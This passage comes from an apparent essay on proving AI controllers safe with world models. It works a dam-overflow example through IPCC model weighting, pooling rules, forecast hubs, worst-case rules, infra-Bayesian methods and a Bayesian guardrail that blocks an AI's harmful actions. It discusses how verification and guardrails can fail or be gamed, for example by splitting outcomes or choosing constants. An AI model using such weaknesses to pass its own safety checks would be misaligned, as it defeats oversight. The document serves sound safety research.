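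This works well for readers with different needs, such as the planner of a beach car park, who can ignore the dashed curve, and the planner of a nuclear power station, who shouldn't. But a safety limit of 0.001 concerns the outcomes that the IPCC puts on the dashed curve. Low confidence means that the evidence is poor, which is no reason to leave a stalled storm out of the dam's overflow risk.

### Who writes the reports and who approves them

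Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected scientists who lead the IPCC's working groups then choose among the nominees, considering expertise, region and gender. *Future Global Climate* (Lee, Marotzke and colleagues, 2021) is the chapter that contains the assessed warming. It had two coordinating authors, from South Korea and Germany, and thirteen lead authors, from countries including Kenya, Senegal, India and the United States.

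Some of the people who assess methods also helped invent them. Erich Fischer, a lead author, co-wrote the 2017 weighting formula. To deal with this, evaluators in the earthquake procedure are asked to weigh their own model like any other. The IPCC relies more on outside criticism. Experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments comment on the final draft of the summary. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the 2021 volume. Review editors check that the authors have responded to comments properly. Kattsov, who had talked of the end of model democracy, was one of the three review editors for this chapter.

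Government delegates then meet the authors and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They must agree on each line by consensus, but the authors can refuse wording that the chapters don't support. Delegates don't edit the chapters this way, but the authors afterwards adjust them to match the approved summary. One such correction, in the first chapter of the IPCC volume, added how confident the authors were in each end of the very likely range for climate sensitivity. The best estimate and the ranges stayed the same.

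Governments can have more influence than that. The draft summary on cutting emissions included figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Delegates in Berlin removed them in 2014, although the figures stayed in the full report. Governments decide what goes into the summary for policymakers but have much less say over how the authors weight the models.

In August 2025 the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors from 111 countries for its Seventh Assessment, which is now under way. The organisers of CMIP7 have set up an Assessment Fast Track, a limited set of experiments that centres run early so that the results are ready in time for the assessment. Centres still choose which models to submit, so CMIP7 could contain another cluster of related or unusually hot models. The new authors will have to decide again how much each model should count.

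### From climate ranges to AI guarantees

A body that certifies AI systems could copy the common experiments immediately. It could require every world model to run the same test cases and publish the results in the same format, so that outsiders could compare them and try their own weights. It could also ask for each model's family tree, though that would be harder to draw if AI systems write the models, as the designers of Safeguarded AI proposed. Two institutions that share no code might use the same language model to write their world models, which could then have the same blind spots. A rule of one model per institution would still count those models as independent.

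The two scales would also be useful. A specification that only limits a probability treats a well-supported estimate of 0.0008 the same as a guess of 0.0008. A regulator could also require a stated level of confidence, and demand more evidence or a larger safety margin when confidence is low.

The lack of observations is a bigger obstacle for AI world models. Climate scientists disagree about clouds and ice, but they test their models against largely the same temperature records, which go back to 1850. They can also check old forecasts, and the IPCC cites work showing that models since about 1970 predicted global warming reasonably well once researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual heating influences. Even so, the IPCC considers it fundamentally difficult to establish whether the models are fit for projections to 2100. A new AI system in a new setting has no comparable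 record, and its own actions may change the surroundings the world model describes.

Climate policy also has no single threshold that turns a model's weight into a yes-or-no decision. When the top of the intermediate range fell from 4.0°C to 3.5°C, governments still had good reason to cut emissions, coastal planners could adjust their designs a little, and nobody's permission to operate depended on the change. For the dam, raising *a* from 0.37 to 0.57 turns a pass into a fail, and the developer who wants the pass may be the one who chooses *a*. A regulator who uses such a formula should set the constants and the measures of fit before anyone runs the verifier.

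## Merging the models into one probability

Once the flood models have weights, someone still has to choose a formula for combining their three probabilities into one. The choice of formula can determine whether the AI controller passes, even if everyone agrees on the weights.

The averages so far have been linear pools. If model *i* gives an overflow the probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the linear pool is

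*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

A *geometric pool* averages the logarithms of the odds, where the odds of an overflow are *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

For small probabilities and equal weights, this is almost the same as taking the cube root of 0.0002 × 0.0008 × 0.005, the product of the three probabilities, which is about 0.00093. A third option is the median, here model B's 0.0008. The last column below shows the weight on C at which the controller fails, if A and B share the rest equally.

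| Rule | Merged yearly risk, equal weights | Limit of 0.001 a year | C's weight at which the verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.002 | not met | 11% |
| Geometric pool | 0.00093 | met | 36% |
| Median | 0.0008 | met | 50% |

A and B average 0.0005, so if C has weight *w*, the linear pool is 0.0005(1 − *w*) + 0.005*w*. This reaches 0.001 when *w* is one ninth, or about 11%.

The rules differ mainly in how they treat very low probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5. The linear pool is about 0.25 and the geometric pool about 0.03. Suppose A's developers revise its risk estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0000002. The linear pool falls only from 0.002 to 0.0019, but the geometric pool falls to a tenth of its former value.

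This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good grounds for the low figure. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), geometric pools typically do better than linear ones on real forecasting data. But A's risk estimate is low partly because A leaves out stalled storms, and a geometric pool lowers the combined estimate as much as it would if A had good grounds for its figure.

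### What each pool keeps and gives up

Statisticians and philosophers compare pooling formulas by listing the properties a good one should have and checking which formulas have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) is more recent, and two of the properties it discusses matter most for the dam.

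One property is agreement with marginal probabilities, which means the merged probability of an overflow should be the same whether the town merges the models' total risks or merges the risk from each cause and adds the results. Linear pools have this property, unlike geometric pools. With more than two outcomes, a geometric pool takes the weighted geometric average of the models' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose nearly all the risk in models A and B comes from ordinary floods, and nearly all the risk in model C from stalled storms.

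| Model or rule | Overflow from an ordinary flood | Overflow from a stalled storm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000199 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.000799 | 0.000001 | 0.0008 |
| C | 0.000001 | 0.004999 | 0.005 |
| Linear pool | 0.000333 | 0.001667 | 0.002 |
| Geometric pool | 0.000054 | 0.000017 | 0.00007 |

Merging the totals gave a geometric pool of 0.00093, but merging the two causes separately gives 0.00007. At least one model assigns each cause a negligible probability, which lowers the average. Splitting the overflow into causes can lower a geometric pool but never raise it, so a developer could pass by describing the danger in more detail. The one-in-a-million entries replace zeros, because a geometric pool is undefined if every outcome gets a zero from some model.

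Linear pools resist this kind of manipulation. Dietrich and List give a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools preserve unanimous opinions and make each event's merged probability depend solely on the models' probabilities for that event.

The drawback is that a model must have the same weight for every event, or the merged probabilities may not add up. This is awkward if model A deserves most of the weight for winter floods and very little for stalled storms. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, suggest merging opinions on basic events first and using the results to constrain the other probabilities. The town could first merge opinions on how often storms stall, then work out what a stalled storm would do, much as in a logic tree.

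A linear pool with fixed weights also ignores evidence about how reliable each source is. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors for probabilities and includes a question about whether Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If either professor thinks it possible, the man will distrust that professor's other answers, but the pool will still give them the same weight. Likewise, a flood model that predicts the reservoir will run dry every winter should get less weight when the pool estimates the probability of an overflow.

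The other property is *external Bayesianity*, which means that evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after merging. Geometric pools have this property, and Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that under certain technical conditions no other pools do.

Suppose a gauge upstream gives a reading that is a hundred times as likely in a year with an overflow as in a year without one. This reading multiplies each model's odds of an overflow by 100. With equal weights, the linear pool is 14% if the town updates the models before merging them, and 17% if it merges them first and then updates the result. The geometric pool is 8.5% either way. Dietrich and List warn that someone could exploit such a gap by choosing when to disclose evidence.

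For a rare disaster, the gap is small unless the warning is strong. If the reading were only ten times as likely with an overflow as without one, the two linear figures would be 1.93% and 1.96%. The gap disappears if the town updates the weights as well as the models. C gave the overflow a higher probability, so it also gave the alarming reading a higher probability, and its weight should rise from 33% to 42%. Both routes then give 17%.

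No formula has both properties unless it adopts one model's answers. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the statistician Dennis Lindley and Genest and Zidek all doubted that this matters much, because a merged distribution isn't anybody's belief and need not behave like one.

Dietrich and List also consider whether the forecasters rely on the same information. If each has separate evidence against an event, the group should think it less likely than any member does, so Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities in that case instead of averaging them. Flood models of one river mostly draw on the same records, and multiplying their probabilities would count those records three times.

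The linear pool is the best default for a limit on the probability of an overflow. If one of the models is right, and each weight is the probability that its model is right, the linear pool equals the probability of an overflow. A one-third chance that C is right adds 0.0017 to that probability, whatever A and B predict. The geometric pool and the median can't be interpreted this way.

### When one of the models is true

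*Bayesian model averaging* is a linear pool in which each model's weight is its probability given the data. That probability is proportional to the model's prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. If A, B and C start with equal weights, the dam's sixty years without an overflow reduce C's weight from 33% to 28%, and the merged risk falls from 0.002 to 0.0017. With no other evidence, the controller would pass only after about 295 years without an overflow.

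Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider such averages for a guardrail that would block an AI system's dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, and one of whom is right. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, which can understate the danger if the member who is right is in the minority. They therefore base their guarantees on cautious but plausible theories instead of the average. These guarantees still require the true theory to have some weight at the start.

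Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) explain in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that if the true model isn't on the list, Bayesian model averaging gives all the weight, as data accumulate, to whichever model is closest to the truth by a measure based on relative entropy. Suppose A gives each day's observed flow a probability 1% higher than C does. If the calculation treats the days as independent, A's weight relative to C's grows by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 days. That extra weight may be justified for everyday flows, but those days provide no evidence about how well either model predicts stalled storms.

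Yao and colleagues also show that the weights can depend on a technical choice that barely affects the predictions. A modeller who knows little about a parameter might represent that uncertainty with a bell curve whose width is 10, 100 or 1,000. If the data then put the parameter between −1 and 1, all three widths give nearly the same predictions, but a width of 100 makes the model about ten times less probable than a width of 10. At the dam, widening the curve from 10 to 100 in C would cut C's weight from 28% to about 4%, and the controller would pass.

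### Stacking when none is

Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking* when none of the models is true. Stacking looks for the mixture that predicts best, without asking which model is most probable. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits each model to the rest and records the probability it gives to the missing observation. After doing this for all *n* observations, the analyst chooses the weights that maximize

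(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln(Σₖ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ)),

where *p*ₖ(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that model *k* gave to observation *i* without having seen it.

Suppose that on 90 of 100 days A gives the observed flow twice the probability that C does, and on the other 10 days C gives it ten times the probability that A does. Bayesian model averaging multiplies these ratios and favours A by 2⁹⁰/10¹⁰, or more than 10¹⁷ to one. Stacking gives A 90% of the weight and C 10%, because a mixture that includes C avoids the large errors A makes on those 10 days.

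In simulations and on real data, Yao and colleagues found that stacking predicted better than Bayesian model averaging when none of the candidate models was true. Stacking is therefore a good choice for everyday river forecasts, but it is much less useful for the safety limit because the left-out days include no overflow. The mixture of A and C gives a risk of 0.00068, but the data don't show whether the stacking weights suit a thousand-year storm.

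### Why simple averages are hard to beat

In decades of comparisons by economists, simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly matched or beaten averages with weights fitted to past performance, even though the best possible weights can't be worse than equal ones. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle* in 2004.

The main explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights, and mistakes in those estimates can add more error to the forecast than good weights would remove. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes this explanation to a 2009 paper by Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis. Suppose two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.2. The best weight for the first is 55%, which gives the average an error variance of 0.545. Equal weights give 0.55, which is less than 1% higher. An analyst who estimates the best weight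 as 65% gets about 0.57, which is worse than using equal weights.

The possible gain is often this small. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, explains that equal weights are exactly right when all the forecasts' errors have the same variance and every pair of errors has the same covariance. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a similar result for whole probability distributions.

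*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds two causes. The world can change after the analyst fits the weights, and when all the forecasts predict poorly, there is little reason to prefer one to another. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that the usual statistical tests can't distinguish fitted weights from simple ones, because variation in the forecasts themselves is large enough to hide the difference.

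These findings are compatible with the record of Cooke's performance weights, which usually did better than equal weights on held-back questions. The experts on his panels differed enormously in calibration, and equal weights work poorly when some experts are very badly calibrated. Estimating weights helps less when forecasters have similar skill or their skill keeps changing.

### The COVID-19 forecast hubs

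The pandemic provided a large public test. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched a forecast hub where any team could submit predictions each week. The hub merged the submissions, and the CDC used the result in its official communications.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models over 79 weeks in 55 places, including the hub's merged forecast and a baseline that repeats the latest weekly number of deaths. The score penalises wide ranges and misses, and is scaled so that the baseline scores 1 and lower is better. The merged forecast scored best, at 0.61, while the single models ranged from 0.63 to 3.17. The merged forecast was rarely the best in a given week and place, but it was the only one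 to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time.

It did less well when the epidemic changed direction, tending to predict too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. In some waves, its 95% ranges contained the true number less than 80% of the time.

Each team submitted 23 quantiles, such as the number of deaths it thought there was a 5% chance of staying below, and the hub averaged the teams' answers at each level instead of using a linear pool. If one model predicts 90 to 110 deaths and another 190 to 210, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 140 to 160, which both models rule out. A linear pool would keep both possibilities. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, acknowledge that a linear pool would show disagreement better, though extreme forecasts would affect it more.

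In July 2020 the hub switched from the mean to the median, because software errors and bad data occasionally produced absurd forecasts. Ray and colleagues then tested whether weighting the models would help. They chose the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. They settled on the method by 3 May 2021 and tested it on forecasts made from then until March 2022.

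The weighted forecasts were better than the unweighted median for US deaths, where a few models did well consistently, but worse for US cases. In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave. Its weight rose just before it missed the peak, and within weeks it had the worst score of all. Limiting any model's weight to 20% or 30% would have made the case forecasts much better, so the hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022. In Europe, the weighted forecasts were worse for both cases and deaths.

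*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) reports on the European hub, which collected forecasts from 48 models for 32 countries over 52 weeks. The merged forecast beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. The team also tried four ways of merging the forecasts, which had these scores relative to the baseline.

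| Forecast | Weighted mean | Unweighted mean | Weighted median | Unweighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Using the median mattered more than weighting the models. Weighting kept extreme forecasts of deaths one week ahead from distorting the mean, but it didn't improve the median at one week and made the median worse at four weeks.

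Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, reanalysed the European data for five countries. Selecting the models with the best recent scores, with or without weights, gave no consistent advantage. They advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median. They found no clear benefit from mixing different types of model, but their sample included no near-identical or consistently poor models, so the finding gives little reason to disregard the code that A and B share.

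### From weekly deaths to a rare accident

By May 2022 the US hub held more than 92 million individual predictions, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, and organisers could check most of them within weeks. The dam, by contrast, has sixty years of records without a single overflow. Fitted weights brought the hubs mixed results even with so much feedback, so a town with none has little reason to trust finely tuned weights. The hubs' results therefore support starting from equal weights and requiring good evidence before departing from them.

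Their evidence for the median is much less relevant. The hubs' score penalises forecasts that are too high or too low, and the median limits the damage from an occasional nonsensical forecast. For a safety limit, the main danger is underestimating the risk. The median at the dam is 0.0008 whether C's risk is 0.005 or 0.5, so it would hide the most serious warning on the list. Ray and colleagues note that sometimes only one or two models captured a period of exponential growth, and that screening out extreme forecasts could have removed those models' forecasts.

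The closest thing to an accident in the hub data is a sudden turn in the epidemic, when the merged forecast did badly. Cramer and colleagues point out that scoring models only on such turns would reward a model that constantly predicts disaster. The town would have the same problem if it judged A, B and C only by past floods that overflowed a dam.

AI systems can sometimes generate evidence faster than a single dam does, because one system can run in many places. If a thousand similar dams used the same controller, model A would predict 0.2 overflows a year among them and model C would predict 5, so a year or two of records would provide much of the evidence needed to tell the models apart. But one storm could hit many of the dams at once, the developer might replace the software before the evidence came in, and the evidence would consist of floods in other towns. Near misses are a safer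 source of evidence, provided the models that predict them well also predict accidents well.

### Showing which model drives the result

A merged probability hides the disagreement behind it. Sherratt and colleagues say that a merged forecast shouldn't replace showing the full range of predictions, and this matters even more when the result is permission to operate. The people who merge the dam's models could publish a table like this one, which uses a linear pool with equal weights.

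| Model | Yearly risk | Weight | Share of the merged risk | Merged risk without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 33% | 3% | 0.0029 |
| B | 0.0008 | 33% | 13% | 0.0026 |
| C | 0.005 | 33% | 83% | 0.0005 |

A model's share is its weight times its risk, divided by the merged risk. By the same calculation, a single curve supplied 13% of the mean hazard at Savannah River. The last column shows the result of leaving out one model at a time and rescaling the other weights, which Becker and colleagues suggest for isolating each model's contribution. When models overlap, as A and B do, removing one may change little because the other remains. Ray and colleagues plan to use *Shapley values*, which average a model's effect over every order in which it could join the group.

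The published result should also name the pooling rule, say who chose it and when, and give the answers under the other rules. The most useful figure to include is the weight at which the verdict changes, because readers can compare it with the weight they would give the disputed model. For the dam, the statement could be as short as: "The merged risk is 0.002 a year, twice the limit. Five sixths of it comes from model C. If A and B count equally, the controller passes only if C has less than 11% of the weight."

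## Requiring the proof to hold in every credible model

A regulator can also decline to merge the models. Under the *worst-case rule*, the verifier checks the AI controller in each model of the credible set separately, and the controller qualifies only if it meets the specification in all of them. If ψ(π, *m*) is the yearly overflow risk of policy π in world model *m*, the rule at the dam is

max ψ(π, *m*) ≤ 0.001,

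where the maximum covers every model in the credible set. Model C's 0.005 is five times the limit, so the controller fails.

The rule removes the need to weight the models. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so a controller that passes under A, B and C also passes under the median or any weighted average of their total risks. Someone who gives C 5% of the weight and someone who gives it 50% can both accept that result. They learn less from a failure, which shows only that some weights would produce a failing average.

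### When nobody can defend the weights

In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research organisation RAND, used the term *deep uncertainty* for cases in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its unknown features are, or how to value the outcomes. Vincent Marchau and his co-editors, in the handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), distinguish people who can at least list the plausible futures from people who know only that they can't. The worst-case rule needs a list of models, so it gives no protection against one that nobody has thought of.

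Hurricane insurance is a working example. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) describes a leading modelling firm that combines 13 models of how often hurricanes reach the Atlantic coast of the United States. Some assume that the Atlantic switches between active and quiet periods, so the present active period may end. Others attribute the quiet 1970s and 1980s to particles in the air, mostly volcanic, that cooled the sea. These models predict more hurricanes because, on their account, no quiet period is due.

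The firm takes a weighted average of the models. But British insurers must plan so that they become insolvent no more than once in 200 years, and there are at most 120 years of usable records. The weights also depend on how the firm scores the models. Australia's weather bureau lists more than 50 techniques for checking probabilistic forecasts, and Roussos and colleagues point out that choosing one means judging between disagreeing experts again.

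The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories that represent a person's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, now called a *credal set*. In Walley's theory, the set gives each event a lower and an upper probability, which he interprets as betting prices. For the dam, these probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.005. The town would therefore pay up to 20p for a ticket that pays £1,000 if the dam overflows this year, and would sell the ticket for £5 or more. Between those prices, it would neither buy nor sell. Someone with a single probability of 0.002 would buy below £2 and sell above it.

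A set alone doesn't determine a decision. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989, *maxmin expected utility*, or maximin for short. It gives an option *f* the value

*V*(*f*) = min Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*f*, *s*),

where *u*(*f*, *s*) is how good the result of *f* is if the world is in state *s*. The sum covers all the states, and the minimum covers every distribution *p* in the set. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest value.

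Maximin fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they give black a probability above one third. No single probability fits both choices. Maximin fits both because it judges each bet by its worst case, which is no black balls for a bet on black and no yellow balls for a bet on "red or yellow".

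### What it costs to satisfy model C

An operator can change a controller that fails. Suppose keeping the reservoir lower divides the overflow risk by six in every model and costs 8% of yearly power revenue. The risk under model C falls to about 0.0008, so the controller passes under all three models.

Lowering the water removes five sixths of the yearly risk of an overflow, so it pays for itself if that reduction, times the cost of an overflow, exceeds 8% of a year's revenue.

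| Model or rule | Yearly risk, full level | Yearly risk, lower level | Cost of an overflow above which lowering pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 0.00003 | 480 years of revenue |
| B | 0.0008 | 0.00013 | 120 years |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.002 | 0.00033 | 48 years |
| C | 0.005 | 0.00083 | 19 years |

If an overflow would cost 500 years of revenue, lowering the water pays under all three models, so the town doesn't need to know which is right. If it would cost 50 years, lowering the water pays under C and barely pays under equal weights, but not under A or B. Maximin gives the same answer as C, because both options do worst under C. If it would cost less than 19 years, lowering the water doesn't pay even under C, and the only reason to do it is that the limit requires it.

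Levi used the worst case more sparingly. His theory first discards any option that isn't best under at least one distribution in the set, and uses the worst case only to choose among the rest. If an overflow would cost 50 years of revenue, the full level is best under A and the lower level is best under C, so both options remain. Levi would then choose the lower level, because its worst case is better.

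The operator can't decide on money alone, because the people who would lose the revenue may not be the people who live below the dam. It should also look for a cheaper change. C's risk comes from stalled storms, so lowering the water only during the season when they can form might achieve most of the risk reduction for much less than 8%.

Maximin compares options, whereas a safety limit tests one option by itself. Suppose human operators run the gates today, with an overflow risk of 0.008 under model C. If the regulator rejected the AI controller because of C, the town would face a higher overflow risk under C than it would with the controller. A regulator who uses the worst-case rule should therefore test the existing arrangement under the same models.

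### Models that contain the truth

A single world model can also include the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models, where feasible, to *over-approximate* the effects of an AI system, that is, to allow everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For instance, a flood model might set only an upper limit on the inflow, such as 900 cubic metres a second, with no best estimate. If the inflow never exceeds that limit and the controller copes with every inflow up to it, the controller will cope with the real inflow. Ammann's programme funds theorists to make such models possible in a wide range of applications.

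Critics doubt that this can work outside simple settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people list the threats directly and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

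Andrew Dickson makes a similar case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only bugs in the program, not the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

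Ammann replied to both critics that a safety model has to be accurate but need not be exact. She argues that one could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and checking that none of them could let the virus in. Because this test is cautious, it would also block some useful gene therapies. She accepts that the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

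Her distinction answers Dickson's point about simulating whole bodies, but not his entire argument. He notes that someone could also do harm by inserting a DNA sequence directly into human cells with gene-editing tools. A test of how viruses enter cells would miss that, because an over-approximation covers only the routes to harm on its list.

Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded either. He finds laughable the idea that anyone could build models that include everything that might happen and still exclude enough to be useful. He likes Ammann's plan to monitor systems while they run, but says that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring can be useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model fits, and a monitor can warn when it no longer does. His doubt about the models themselves will remain unanswered until somebody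 builds one for a hard case.

In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of formal methods points to the world's five million bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them and know where the rules stop applying, so a proof that a design follows the rules is worth having. This is a good argument for bridges, but Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade. Developers can't safely learn from one failure at a time, as bridge engineers could, when an AI system might cause a catastrophe.

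### Infra-Bayesian methods

One problem with maximin is that a decision-maker can abandon a plan that looked best at the start once evidence arrives. Suppose the reservoir's operator has two models of next month, X and Y. In a wet month, the controller can hold the water or release it early.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a wet month | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Revenue in a dry month | 10 | 10 |
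| Revenue in a wet month if it holds the water | 8 | 4 |
| Revenue in a wet month if it releases early | 5 | 5 |

Before the month begins, a plan to hold the water is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 under X and 9.4 under Y. A plan to release early is worth 5.5 under X and 9.5 under Y. The worst cases are 8.2 and 5.5, so maximin favours holding. If the month then turns out wet, holding is worth 8 under X and 4 under Y, while releasing is worth 5 under both, so maximin favours releasing. X predicted a wet month and Y didn't, but a bare set of models has no weights that could record this.

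*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, fixes the inconsistency by attaching two numbers to each distribution μ in the set. The value of a plan *f* is

min (λE[*f*] + *b*),

where E[*f*] is the average result of *f* under μ, and the minimum covers the whole set. After an observation, λ shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model gave to what happened, and *b* stores the value of what could have happened but didn't. In the wet month, X has λ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 × 10 = 1, while Y has λ = 0.1 and *b* = 9. Holding is worth 0.9 × 8 + 1 = 8.2 under X and 0.1 × 4 + 9 = 9.4 under Y. These are the same figures as before the rain, so the controller keeps to its plan.

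In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built the first working learner of this kind. They tested it mainly on *bandits*, games in which a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. When the set contained only one distribution, the learner behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner, as it should.

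In one game, the first machine paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. An opponent might be changing the odds at every turn. The infra-Bayesian program always chose the second machine, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first machine paid better for a long time, because the opponent might be luring it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread probability evenly over the possible odds would make the same choice.

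Another game is more like the dam example. One machine paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones, the player occasionally lost 1,000 points by using the 70% machine. The infra-Bayesian program did not give a probability for being in a risky world. The table compares it with a Bayesian program that always chose the machine with the best expected result. *Regret* is how much worse a program is expected to do than a player who knows everything.

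| Share of risky worlds | Program | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the program against a badly wrong prior, but a Bayesian with the right prior did just as well. In mostly safe worlds, caution lost the program a lot of reward. Choosing the worse machine loses a player 0.4 a turn on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing it 99 times.

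The Bayesian could also have avoided the trap with a prior that was less extreme but still wrong. The regrets imply that the trap went off on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 points a pull. At that rate, a Bayesian who knew which machine gave more points would avoid that machine if they put the probability of a risky world above about 4%. The two approaches differ when someone wrongly gives a disaster a very small probability. At the dam, for example, averaging and the worst-case rule lead to different verdicts only when C gets less than 11% of the weight.

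These are toy problems, with few outcomes and no multi-step planning. Aryal and colleagues also ran a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second box behind. Their program chose correctly at every level of predictor accuracy they tried. Infra-Bayesian methods can handle such cases because they evaluate whole policies. This ability could matter for world models in which people anticipate what an AI system will do, though the program in this test had the rules in advance.

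### A guardrail based on plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues use a worst case for their guardrail, but only over theories that the data have left reasonably probable. They rank the theories by probability given the data, *P*₁ being the highest. The theory in place *n* stays in the set if

*P*ₙ ≥ α(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory in the set gives it too high a probability of harm.

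The designers also choose δ, the chance of failure they accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the set. As long as the true theory is in the set, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns.

The proof uses a fact about Bayesian updating. If a theory is true, 1/*P* for that theory doesn't rise on average as data come in. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that offers no expected profit. The chance that such a price ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty, because otherwise an investor could profit by buying the share and waiting. So the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior probability. If α is lower than that level, the theory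 has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set.

Suppose the town starts with equal probabilities for A, B and C and accepts a δ of 5%. Then α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. After sixty years without an overflow, C still has a probability of 28%, so it stays in the set and the bound is 0.005. C would drop out after roughly 750 years without an overflow. If the town used an average instead, the controller would pass after about 295.

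A 5% chance that the bound fails is large compared with a limit of 0.001 a year, but reducing δ widens the set of credible models. The town also has to guess the true theory's prior probability. If the town had given C a prior of only 1%, α would have to be below 0.0005 to protect against the possibility that C is true.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit with ten levers. The program could pull up to 25 times and tried to get high rewards, but a reward above a certain threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. They averaged the results over 10,000 games. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

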